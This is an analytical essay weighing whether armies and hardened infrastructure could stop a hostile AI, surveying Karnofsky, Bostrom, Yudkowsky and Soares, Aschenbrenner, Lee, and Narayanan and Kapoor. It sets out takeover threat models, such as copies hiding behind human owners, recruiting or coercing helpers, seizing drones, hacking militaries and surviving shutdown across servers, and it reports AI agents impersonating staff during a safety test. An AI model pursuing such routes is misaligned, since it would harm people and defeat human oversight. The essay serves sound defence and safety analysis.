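# Could conventional military and infrastructure defences stop a highly capable AI?

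## What it would mean for an AI to fight and to be stopped

The question of whether armies and protected infrastructure could stop a highly capable AI belongs partly to AI safety research and partly to defence analysis. A *hostile AI* is an AI system, or many cooperating copies of one, that acts to take power from humans. Whether such a system will ever exist is a separate debate; the question here is how a fight with one would go. Humans would rely on *conventional defences*, the non-nuclear means of stopping an attacker (guns, missiles, jammers, lasers, mines, troops, fortifications), and on measures that keep power stations, factories and networks running under attack.

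People who have thought hard about this give very different answers, partly because they count different outcomes as a victory for the AI. In a 2022 Cold Takes blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky counted humanity as defeated if "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, described a much stricter test in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team counted only the death of every human. Vermeer pointed out that a disease killing 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that killed nearly everyone and ruled over the remaining 800,000 would meet Karnofsky's definition but not Vermeer's, so the two could disagree about who would win while expecting the same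 events.

Writers define victory differently, and they also make different assumptions about how capable the AI is and what resources it starts with.

### How capable the AI is

The least exotic attacker is a very large number of AI copies, each about as able as a skilled person. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post estimates how many copies there would be of a system that can do anything a human could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for running one copy. At that rate, the computation used for training would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100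 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

These inputs are rough. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using the central estimate with nothing else changed cuts the count to about 30 million, which is still an enormous staff. But its advantage is in numbers and coordination, and enough human engineers with enough time could also design any weapon it designed.

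An AI moderately better than the best humans would plan better than the best general and design better than the best engineer, by roughly the margin between a champion and a strong professional. It would still have to test prototypes, wait for deliveries and guess at what its opponents were hiding. Human officers would recognise most of what it did, though perhaps too late to counter it.

A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says such a system would have "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, these include breaking into software across the world, manipulating people, generating great wealth quickly, and developing weapons that are cheap, fast to build and strong enough to overpower human militaries. What armies have learned from fighting drones and missiles would be a poor guide to stopping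 such an AI, because it may attack in ways that no army has planned for.

An AI could become more capable over time. Karnofsky notes that human-level copies could work on getting more copies out of the same hardware. They could also work on designing better successors. How long a defence must hold out, and how strong an opponent it must face, then depends on how fast that research goes.

### What the AI starts with

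A *foothold* is the physical resources an AI controls when fighting starts: computers, money, human helpers, factories or weapons. Four starting positions come up often.

An AI with only network access can write to people, trade, rent computing time and attack other computers, but it owns nothing physical that a soldier could identify. Karnofsky compares it to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation "just by using the Internet".

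An AI is in a stronger position if it has money, hidden computers and human helpers. In the Cold Takes scenarios, the helpers may be deceived, threatened, or won over by honest promises of good treatment later. The helpers rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the records show only human owners and the authorities have little reason to investigate.

An AI with its own factories and weapons has what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where it can run servers, do research and build military equipment in safety. By this stage governments may know about it but hesitate to attack, as they do today with many small but well-armed countries.

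Finally, the AI may control weapons that armies already use. Each weapon it takes over weakens the army and strengthens the AI. For example, if the AI takes control of 400 of an army's 1,000 drones within an hour, the army then has 600 drones against the AI's 400, and the AI has not had to build any.

Which of these an AI would have depends heavily on what people do beforehand. If companies and armies put AI everywhere, they hand over much of the foothold themselves. Restraint carries a risk of its own, in Karnofsky's view: a world with plenty of computers and few AIs leaves a single escaped system with little competition for server space. Vermeer's team came at the same matter from the other end and listed four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. It would need

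- the objective of causing extinction,
- control of the physical systems that create the threat,
- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough,
- the ability to keep going without humans to support it.

An AI with only network access runs on electricity that human crews supply, so it may destroy itself if it destroys the society that employs them.

Capability and foothold can substitute for each other up to a point, and much of the disagreement is about where that point lies. People who expect humans to lose tend to think a clever enough AI could turn a small foothold into a large one before anyone reacted, while those who expect defences to hold tend to think building things in the physical world is slow and visible, whoever does the planning.

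### What counts as stopping it

The word "stopped" covers at least four results.

| Result | Humans have achieved it when |
|---|---|
| Human survival | enough people live for the species to continue |
| Control of territory | human forces decide who and what moves through a place |
| Control of government | humans still make the binding decisions and can enforce them |
| Switching the AI off | no working copy runs anywhere, and nobody can restart one |

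A defence can defeat an AI's attack and still fail to stop the AI. Suppose a hostile AI runs in 40 rented server halls and sends 2,000 drones against one country's power grid. Air defences destroy 1,950 of them, and engineers repair the damage from the other 50 within a week. Hardly anyone dies. The police then trace and close 38 of the halls. By ordinary military standards this is a crushing victory, since the defenders have destroyed about 97 percent of the attacking force and closed 95 percent of its bases. But each hall held a complete copy of the AI, so the two that the police missed contain everything it needs to start again, including whatever it learned from the first attempt. Killing 95 percent of an army usually ends it, but the percentage destroyed matters much less when the enemy is software that can copy itself.

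The results also differ in how long they last. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, argues against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that once humans have lost control, they will probably not regain it, and the AI can then take as long as it likes over whatever it plans to do with them. If that is right, survival under an AI's rule could end at any time, and Vermeer's result, even if correct, is less reassuring than it seems. But the argument depends on the AI keeping control permanently, which it might not manage from a small or fragile foothold.

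Bostrom calls the strongest position a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. An AI with such a lead would control territory and government whether or not it had killed anybody, and it might gain that control without a battle. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* distinguishes a quick "rogue AI" event from "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose control bit by bit. Air defences and minefields would have no targets in a gradual disempowerment. Conventional defences matter only where the AI, or somebody acting for it, uses force or has equipment that force can reach.

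### How a defence works

Nearly every defence against an attacking weapon goes through four steps. If a drone is flying towards a power station, the defenders first have to *detect* it, using radar, cameras, microphones or radio receivers. Next they *identify* it, since the object might be a bird, a friendly aircraft or a cheap decoy. This usually requires *sensor fusion*, which combines data from many sensors into one estimate of what is where. Then a person or machine must *decide* whether to fire and with what. Militaries call the people, machines and links that carry out this step *command and control*. Last, the defenders *engage* the drone. They can fire an *interceptor* (a missile, drone or shell that destroys an incoming weapon), burn it with a laser, or use *electronic warfare* to jam or deceive its radio link and navigation.

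Every step must work to stop a drone, so small weaknesses compound. If each of the four steps works 95 percent of the time, all four work together only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), and roughly 185 of 1,000 drones get through. This calculation overstates the defence's reliability because it treats failures as independent, whereas a jammed radar misses every drone at once. The defence can also be overwhelmed by *saturation*, which means sending more weapons at once than it can engage. Any drones beyond that number arrive unopposed, however reliable each step is.

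Time pressure is greatest when deciding whether to fire. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described how navies have dealt with this. Since at least the 1980s, some air and missile defences have had an automatic mode. Once the crew switches it on, the system finds and shoots down incoming threats without further human approval. Crews have seldom used these modes in war, and there have been accidents, including several friendly-fire incidents involving US Patriot batteries in 2003.

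Scharre also reserves the word *swarm* for many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another. Ten thousand drones that share what they find and attack together from several directions are a much greater threat than 10,000 that each hunt for a target separately. When Scharre gave the interview, the drones in Ukraine were numerous but mostly under remote control, and did not really cooperate.

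Infrastructure defence deals with weapons and intruders that get past these defences. It includes *hardening*, which makes equipment more difficult to damage, enter or misuse, as well as spare transformers, backup generators, hand-operated controls, guards at the gate, and repair crews who know the site. Against a human enemy, these measures are meant to keep essential services running. An AI would also want the power stations, data centres, factories and arsenals for its own foothold, so hardening them slows its growth as well as limiting the harm it does.

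### AI and armed forces at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Their abilities are uneven, so they are hard to place on the scale above. They already outperform nearly everyone in some branches of mathematics, but forecasters still disagree about when a single system will be able to do everything a remote worker can.

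One of the two main uses of AI in armed forces is software that helps commanders choose targets. The US military's main tool of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In the same report, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. This figure measures speed, and it comes from an official praising an official programme. There is less evidence on whether such tools improve the choice of targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harper also reports a shortage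 of secure computers, since the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

The other place is the weapon itself. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each one, and most drones in Ukraine do not yet do this. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian model, used by dozens of units, whose pilot picks the target and then lets go of the controls. The onboard computer flies the last 500 metres, which makes the drone difficult to jam. Russia has gone further at least once. On 6 July 2026, a drone with no antenna killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, calls this the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous attack drone. The drone carried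 a small commercial Nvidia computer. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of such drones is plausible within a few years.

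None of these drones could plausibly be the hostile AI itself. The head of the Ukrainian firm told NPR that they are "just sort of calculators", which seems a fair description of image-recognition software. A hostile AI also couldn't take over a drone in flight if the drone had no antenna. The battle-management systems look like a more serious vulnerability, because they connect sensors, commanders and weapons across a whole front. Ukraine is developing one called DELTA, and Russia is issuing its own, Svod, to front-line units. Both governments say that a human makes the final choice. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London quoted in the Dominican Republic Post article, doubts that outsiders can check this and says that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests.

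International law is unlikely to slow any of this soon. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among the opponents (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Instead, a group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

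## The case that human forces would lose

There are two independent arguments that human forces would lose. Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could become too numerous and well supplied for armies to cope with. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Leopold Aschenbrenner expect a superintelligence, or in Aschenbrenner's case a country that has one, to produce weapons and plans that no existing army could match. Karnofsky's argument does not depend on superintelligence, so showing that superintelligence is impossible would not refute it.

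### The argument from numbers

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumes that AIs try to overthrow humanity and considers only how the fight would go. His argument has five premises. Those marked testable in the list concern things that already exist in some form, such as data centres, factories and command systems, so present-day evidence bears on them.

1. Developers build an AI that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely.
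2. The available computers can run it in numbers that rival the human workforce.
3. The copies cooperate against people, at least as quickly and reliably as human organisations do. (Testable: faster coordination)
4. Some copies obtain computers and premises that humans cannot shut down. (Testable: a secure foothold)
5. From there they build or take over enough weapons to overpower human forces. (Testable: enough production)

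In this argument, the AI would win for the same reasons that a large, rich country usually beats a small, poor one, and it would not need to outthink anyone.

The claim about numbers rests on an estimate of some 300 million copies, which Karnofsky gets by dividing the computation used for training by what one copy uses in a year. In his footnotes, he assumes that the system arrives around 2036, earlier than Ajeya Cotra thought most likely in her report. He also assumes a training run of 10³⁰ operations, which is about ten times what Cotra expected to be possible by then but at the low end of what she thought such a system might need. Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions would give even more copies, only later. This is because a system that takes more computation to train needs bigger computers, which are then free to run copies of it.

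Karnofsky also treats 300 million copies as a starting point. He thinks they could earn money and rent more hardware, which could quickly lead to billions of copies with an economy of their own as large as the human one.

### How the inputs have changed since 2022

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's number. For that run, the same division gives about 160,000 copies, less than a tenth of the number of people in the US armed forces. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a run will reach 10³⁰ operations a little under five years after the current record, well before 2036.

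Karnofsky probably overestimated the computing power needed to run each AI, and so underestimated how many could run. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* made an estimate based on tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. One method assumed that a person thinks at about 240,000 tokens per working day. The other used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people an hour. Together they suggested that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks within the model's ability, though the estimates ranged from 400,000 to 300 million. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second would give only about 1.2 million on the same hardware.

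Prices have fallen quickly too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If human-level AI followed that trend, the money that ran 1 million copies would run 13 million a year later. But the decline slows from about 75-fold a year, when a level of performance is new, to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suspect that companies charge a premium at first and then lose it to competition, in which case part of the fall comes from lower profit margins, not from each copy using less computing. The 13-fold figure also comes from five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), none of which is much like running a factory or planning a military campaign.

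However, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running the newest and best models has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance got cheaper. The first AI able to do any remote job will presumably be among the newest and best models of its time, so it could be expensive and fairly scarce for its first year or so. Defenders would have that long to prepare for the much larger population that followed.

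The biggest change is in hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production of AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027 and how many agents those chips could run. For today's best models, they could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Agents don't sleep or take weekends off, so they could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than the number of chips suggests. It grew 4.6-fold in one year, compared with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

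| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2022 inputs | just over 300 million copies |
| Same formula, largest known training run | about 160,000 copies |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 | about 7 million workers |
| Li and Bye, chips made 2025–2027, best models | 33 to 171 million agents |
| Li and Bye, same chips, a cheaper model | about 1.9 billion agents |

So the hardware for a population on Karnofsky's scale may exist by about 2028, eight years ahead of his date. However, Li and Bye's figures cover three years of worldwide chip production. A hostile AI that controlled 1 percent of those chips could run between 330,000 and 1.7 million agents, far fewer than the number of human workers.

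Those agents also can't yet do what Karnofsky's argument requires. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its general capability index. The research feedback loop isn't complete either. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research. These findings apply to the models of late 2026 and could be out of date within a year.

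### How the copies might avoid shutdown

Karnofsky accepts that humans could switch off the servers, which makes things harder for the AIs. He still expects a large population of AIs to find a way around this. They could hide, for instance behind human owners or by pretending to do ordinary work, or they could deter attack with weapons and human allies.

The difficult step for the AI would be moving from hiding to deterrence. On Karnofsky's figures, 300 million copies need 3 × 10²² operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ and draws more than a kilowatt once cooling and the rest of the server are included. The copies would therefore need 30 million chips and over 30 gigawatts, the output of more than 30 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need a fraction of this power, but still too much to hide. Three million copies would need around 300 megawatts,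 which a single large data centre can use, and would still outnumber the US armed forces. Karnofsky's claim that a huge population could live in a relatively small space is probably right for millions of copies and wrong, for now, for hundreds of millions.

Weapons would be harder to hide than copies of the AI, because a factory takes in metal and electricity and ships finished goods, while a research team leaves few traces outside its own computers. Karnofsky suggests that people might do the manufacturing without knowing its purpose, or that the AI might take control of weapons that armies already own. If neither worked, the AI's base would for a time be big enough to notice but too weak to defend itself. The argument from numbers is most open to doubt here, and Karnofsky acknowledges that this part of his account is speculative.

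His case is stronger because the AI needs to succeed only once. Suppose that 50 AI systems escape human control over several years, and each has a 5 percent chance of establishing a secure base. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since defenders would learn from the failures and close the gaps that earlier systems used. But the systems would have many places to try. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the top developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a government that secured only their data centres would leave most of the hardware unguarded.

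Karnofsky's argument also depends heavily on the premise that AIs all over the world would cooperate against humans, including the AIs that people rely on for defence. He therefore gives little weight to the objection that rival AIs would keep one another in check.

### The argument from capability

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes cognitive superpowers that include skill at improving AI and at strategy. An AI doesn't need all of them at the start, because if it is good enough at AI research, it can build a successor that has the others.

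Of an AI's possible superpowers, strategy matters most to a defender. An AI with superhuman strategic skill would not attempt a takeover that humans might detect and stop. It would wait to attack until it had good reason to expect to win. Defenders could therefore defeat many attacks by weaker systems and still learn very little about how they would do against this one.

Bostrom also thinks that keeping power takes much less ability than winning it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on superpowers, describes a threshold above which a patient, well-coordinated system with no opponents could use the resources of much of the universe. The threshold seems to be low. Humans are already intelligent enough to pass it, but they are not coordinated enough and they have opponents. The case therefore depends on whether the AI could first get rid of its opponents. On this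 point, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same guide, objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have no doubt that humanity would lose. Chapter 6 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "We'd Lose". According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, whether the technologies involved are physically possible, and whether developing them would take too long to matter.

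They are confident that human forces would lose, but they don't claim to know how. Similarly, a person playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single one of its moves. The second part of their book tells a detailed story of human extinction, but in the book's *Resources for Part II* they say that the story isn't a prediction and warn readers against getting fixed on one narrative. Showing that one particular plan would fail therefore doesn't refute them. This also makes their conclusion very hard to test, since no experiment can rule out a plan that nobody has thought of.

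The chess comparison is limited because both players start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king and a few pawns against a full set, a decent club player would beat it, and in a real conflict humans would start with nearly all the armies, mines and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to show that the real world contains powerful moves that nobody has yet discovered. Malo Bourgon, who runs their institute, claimed that it does on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said that an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants could develop technologies that people would now struggle to imagine, and would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The host compared this to peoples who met invaders with far better weapons. The claim is plausible, since few military planners in 1900 could have described a nuclear weapon, but it leaves open how soon the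 discoveries would come and how much equipment they would take. A review in Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually overthrow humanity.

### Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead

In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years. In his scenario, billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would build more robot factories until the leader could produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones, and better sensors would find even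 the quietest submarines. He adds that none of this requires "godlike" advances, because the coalition's advantages in 1991 were things like guided bombs and better night sights.

His numbers are roughly consistent. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. A one-year lead equals only ten, so the low end of his range requires even faster progress.

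Whether weapons research could speed up tenfold depends on how much of it is thinking rather than building and testing. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, with eight spent on design and analysis and two on building and testing prototypes. If AI cut the eight years to nothing, the missile would still take two, a fivefold gain. To reach tenfold, the AI would also have to halve the prototype time, perhaps by relying more on simulation or by running many tests at once. Epoch AI raised a similar problem for AI research in July 2026, reporting that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could slow progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Aschenbrenner concedes that there will be "many frictions" but doesn't estimate them.

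Production looks slower than invention, even on his own figures. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy slightly more than doubles in three years, so a side with a short lead would have much better weapons well before it had overwhelming numbers of them. However, arms factories could grow faster than the economy as a whole.

Aschenbrenner is writing about a contest between states, mainly the United States and China. A state with superintelligence already has territory, factories, an army and a legal right to all of them. A hostile AI might have none of these, and would have to get them while people were trying to stop it. Put together with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky and Soares's, his argument for a hostile AI would run like this:

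1. An AI becomes far better than the best humans at research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.
2. It keeps running for long enough to use those abilities. (Testable: a secure foothold)
3. Its research quickly yields weapons decades ahead of existing ones, and sensors that find what armies try to hide. (Testable: better sensing)
4. It can make this equipment in the quantities that a war requires. (Testable: enough production)
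5. It can direct its forces faster than human commanders can respond. (Testable: faster coordination)

Aschenbrenner gives reasons to believe the premises about research and production, but he takes the foothold for granted.

He also sketches a quicker route, in which a lead of only months might be enough. The first superintelligences could be so good at hacking that they could shut down older militaries before anyone had built a new generation of weapons. If so, the AI would need to produce far less, because it wouldn't have to outbuild an army whose equipment no longer worked. This seems to me the most worrying version of the argument. The attack's success would depend mainly on how many weapons, power stations and command systems an intruder could reach through a network.

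### "It has no body" and "we would see it coming"

Karnofsky answers the first objection by arguing that an AI can act through others. It can recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. This is enough to show that software can have large physical effects. The head of a multinational company runs its factories in much the same way, almost entirely through messages and payments.

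It doesn't show that the effects could grow to the size of a war. People who would rent out a warehouse to a stranger might stop cooperating once they learned that the stranger was fighting their own government. Threats and sincere promises of good treatment would keep some of them cooperating, but nobody knows how many. Karnofsky's answer will get stronger as companies and armies buy more robots, because an AI that controls machines needs people less.

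Karnofsky expects some warning signs of an AI takeover but doubts that they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Until then, most of them avoid isolated attacks that would obviously fail. An AI takeover might come with even less warning than a revolution. Would-be rebels often hold back because they can't tell how many others will join them, and their attempts to find out give them away. Copies of a single AI might have much less need to check whether the others would join.

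He also predicts scattered incidents that don't lead the world to stop using AI, and so far events have followed that pattern. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI agents had probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff the month before, during another organisation's safety evaluation. The agents reached no private data. Four days after publishing that account, Epoch AI published its test of the latest models on office work.

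A warning can still be useful even if it doesn't reveal a plot or persuade anyone to give up AI. An army that reads about AI agents impersonating staff can disconnect its weapons from outside networks and require two people to approve each software update, which would better protect it even against a takeover it didn't expect. Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions gives good reason to doubt that humans would foresee the decisive moment, but it does much less to show that they would be unprepared.

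## The case that human defences would hold

People who expect humans to win argue that an AI would be slow to turn its intelligence into power. Few of them think an army could outwit a superintelligence. But even the best plan needs factories, fuel, vehicles and people willing to follow orders, and getting these takes time and attracts attention. An AI could therefore be far cleverer than its opponents and still too weak to beat them, perhaps for long enough for them to stop it.

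### Control of the physical world

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this argument in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in 2023. Lee finds it plausible that millions of AI programmers will one day speed up AI research and produce systems smarter than people. But he disagrees with Bostrom about what happens next, arguing that ruling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

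His main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could produce a powerful new weapon, but he couldn't build it himself. The US government spent billions of dollars and employed tens of thousands of people to build the bomb, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. Lee thinks an AI with an idea for a superweapon would need the same kind of help, and would also have to stop its helpers from keeping the weapon.

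Lee thinks people overrate what intelligence alone did for humanity. A modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years would probably starve or be killed by Neanderthals before making a gun. Humans became powerful by forming large societies whose members could specialise in mining, metalworking and thousands of other jobs. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes AI takeover seriously, agrees with much of this. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he attributes human power to minds working with the culture and technology they inherit. But a hostile AI would inherit these too. Unlike the time traveller, it could read most of what engineers have written and order parts from the same suppliers as everyone else.

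In a reply to readers of Understanding AI, with Karnofsky's argument in mind, Lee considered whether those suppliers would help an AI build an army. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. In most developed countries, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Skilled workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build ports and airports first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but Lee thinks a global war also requires heavy equipment that only larger plants can make.

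This is a good answer to Karnofsky's idea of an AI headquarters because it goes through the practical options one by one. However, Lee assumes that the AI is an outsider. An arms company already has its permits, and a government can build weapons openly, so an AI that ran the software for either might not need to hide any construction. Cheap drones have also made it less certain that a war needs heavy equipment.

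Lee argued in his original essay that an AI would find conspirators hard to recruit, because they would have to keep a secret from friends and family for months or years, and because people tend to trust old friends and face-to-face conversation more than messages from strangers. One reader objected that an AI wouldn't need loyal conspirators, since warehouse workers and drivers already follow a computer's instructions without asking why. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams and consumer drones to taking over the world.

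The claim about trust looks weaker now. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. Being attached to a chatbot is very different from being willing to commit treason for it, but an AI with a large audience might need only a tiny fraction of its users to help. If one user in 100,000 would help, an AI with 500 million users would have 5,000 potential helpers. It would be difficult for the AI to find them without alarming anyone else.

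Lee is also fairly unworried about cyberattacks on infrastructure. He asked Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, for the most important recent hacks with physical effects. Middelsteadt named three from the previous 15 years, including a 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid that cut off power to about 200,000 people. Utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Lee concluded that such attacks would still be only a nuisance even if they became 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging.

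That would mean about 20 attacks a year. If each were ten times the size of the Ukrainian one, it would cut power to 2 million people. A large country could cope with one every few weeks. It would have much more trouble if all 20 came on the same night and left 40 million people without power, because there would be too few repair crews. A patient AI would have good reason to save its attacks and launch them together, so the yearly average is a poor guide to the danger.

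Lee's optimism also depends on people keeping control of the machines. He wrote that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He thought this could be avoided because it would take decades for robots to do a large share of the world's physical work, leaving plenty of time to change course. If robots or autonomous weapons spread faster, his argument gets weaker even if he is right about intelligence.

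### Why a clever AI would still need experiments

In his review *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), Lee points out a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of what comes out. They compare this to evolution, which produced the peacock's tail. Yet they also guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week and then design new forms of life.

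Living things are grown too, so Lee doubts that intelligence alone could predict how a redesigned organism would behave. He has the same doubt about battles and elections. At some point the AI would have to try something in the real world and wait for the result. Sarah Constantin holds a similar view. She has become much less sceptical about AI in general, and in *Rethinking AI* she now expects the industry to create minds as intelligent as people's, but she still believes that mastery of the physical world must come from interacting with it.

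There may also be limits to prediction that no amount of intelligence can overcome. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that such limits exist for the behaviour of the human brain, among other things. One reason a limit can arise is chaos, in which tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If an error doubles every τ days, a forecast that starts with error ε stays within an acceptable error Δ for

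T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε) days.

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would keep the forecast useful for about 20 more days, because errors take about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Getting another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. An AI could therefore be vastly better than people at measurement and calculation and still predict only a few weeks further ahead.

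This is a real obstacle to a long, detailed plan for conquering the world. It is less of an obstacle to winning a war, because a commander who can't predict next month can still react faster than the enemy and choose plans that work in many circumstances. An AI could also run many experiments at once, but it would need laboratories and test ranges, so Lee's point about physical resources would still apply.

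### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument based on how new technologies spread. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides intelligence into capability and power. Roughly, capability is how well a system can perform tasks, and power is how much it can change the world around it. They complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor said that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world. For example, an AI that can design an excellent missile gains power only if it gets access to a factory that will make the missile.

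Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, writing that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI can't remove such limits by improving its own code. It might make itself ten times better at engineering and still have no mine, power line or building permit. For this reason, they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, which was the main question for their critic Scott Alexander.

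In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. This matters to anyone planning a country's defences, because many of these limits last only as long as people maintain them.

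They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would find it hard to judge the best moment to attack and would have trouble recruiting helpers, though it could still offer some people good pay.

Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends mainly on tools. Better AI would give human forecasters better tools, which would narrow the gap between them and AI. But this works only if people have AI they can trust. It would help much less if their best tools were copies of the hostile AI.

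Their evidence about slow adoption is also a weaker guide to a hostile AI than to a commercial product. They note that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, and that less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after release. Habit, cost and regulation can delay people who choose whether to adopt a technology, but a hostile AI that broke into a machine wouldn't need its owner to adopt anything. It would still have to wait for physical processes such as construction and shipping.

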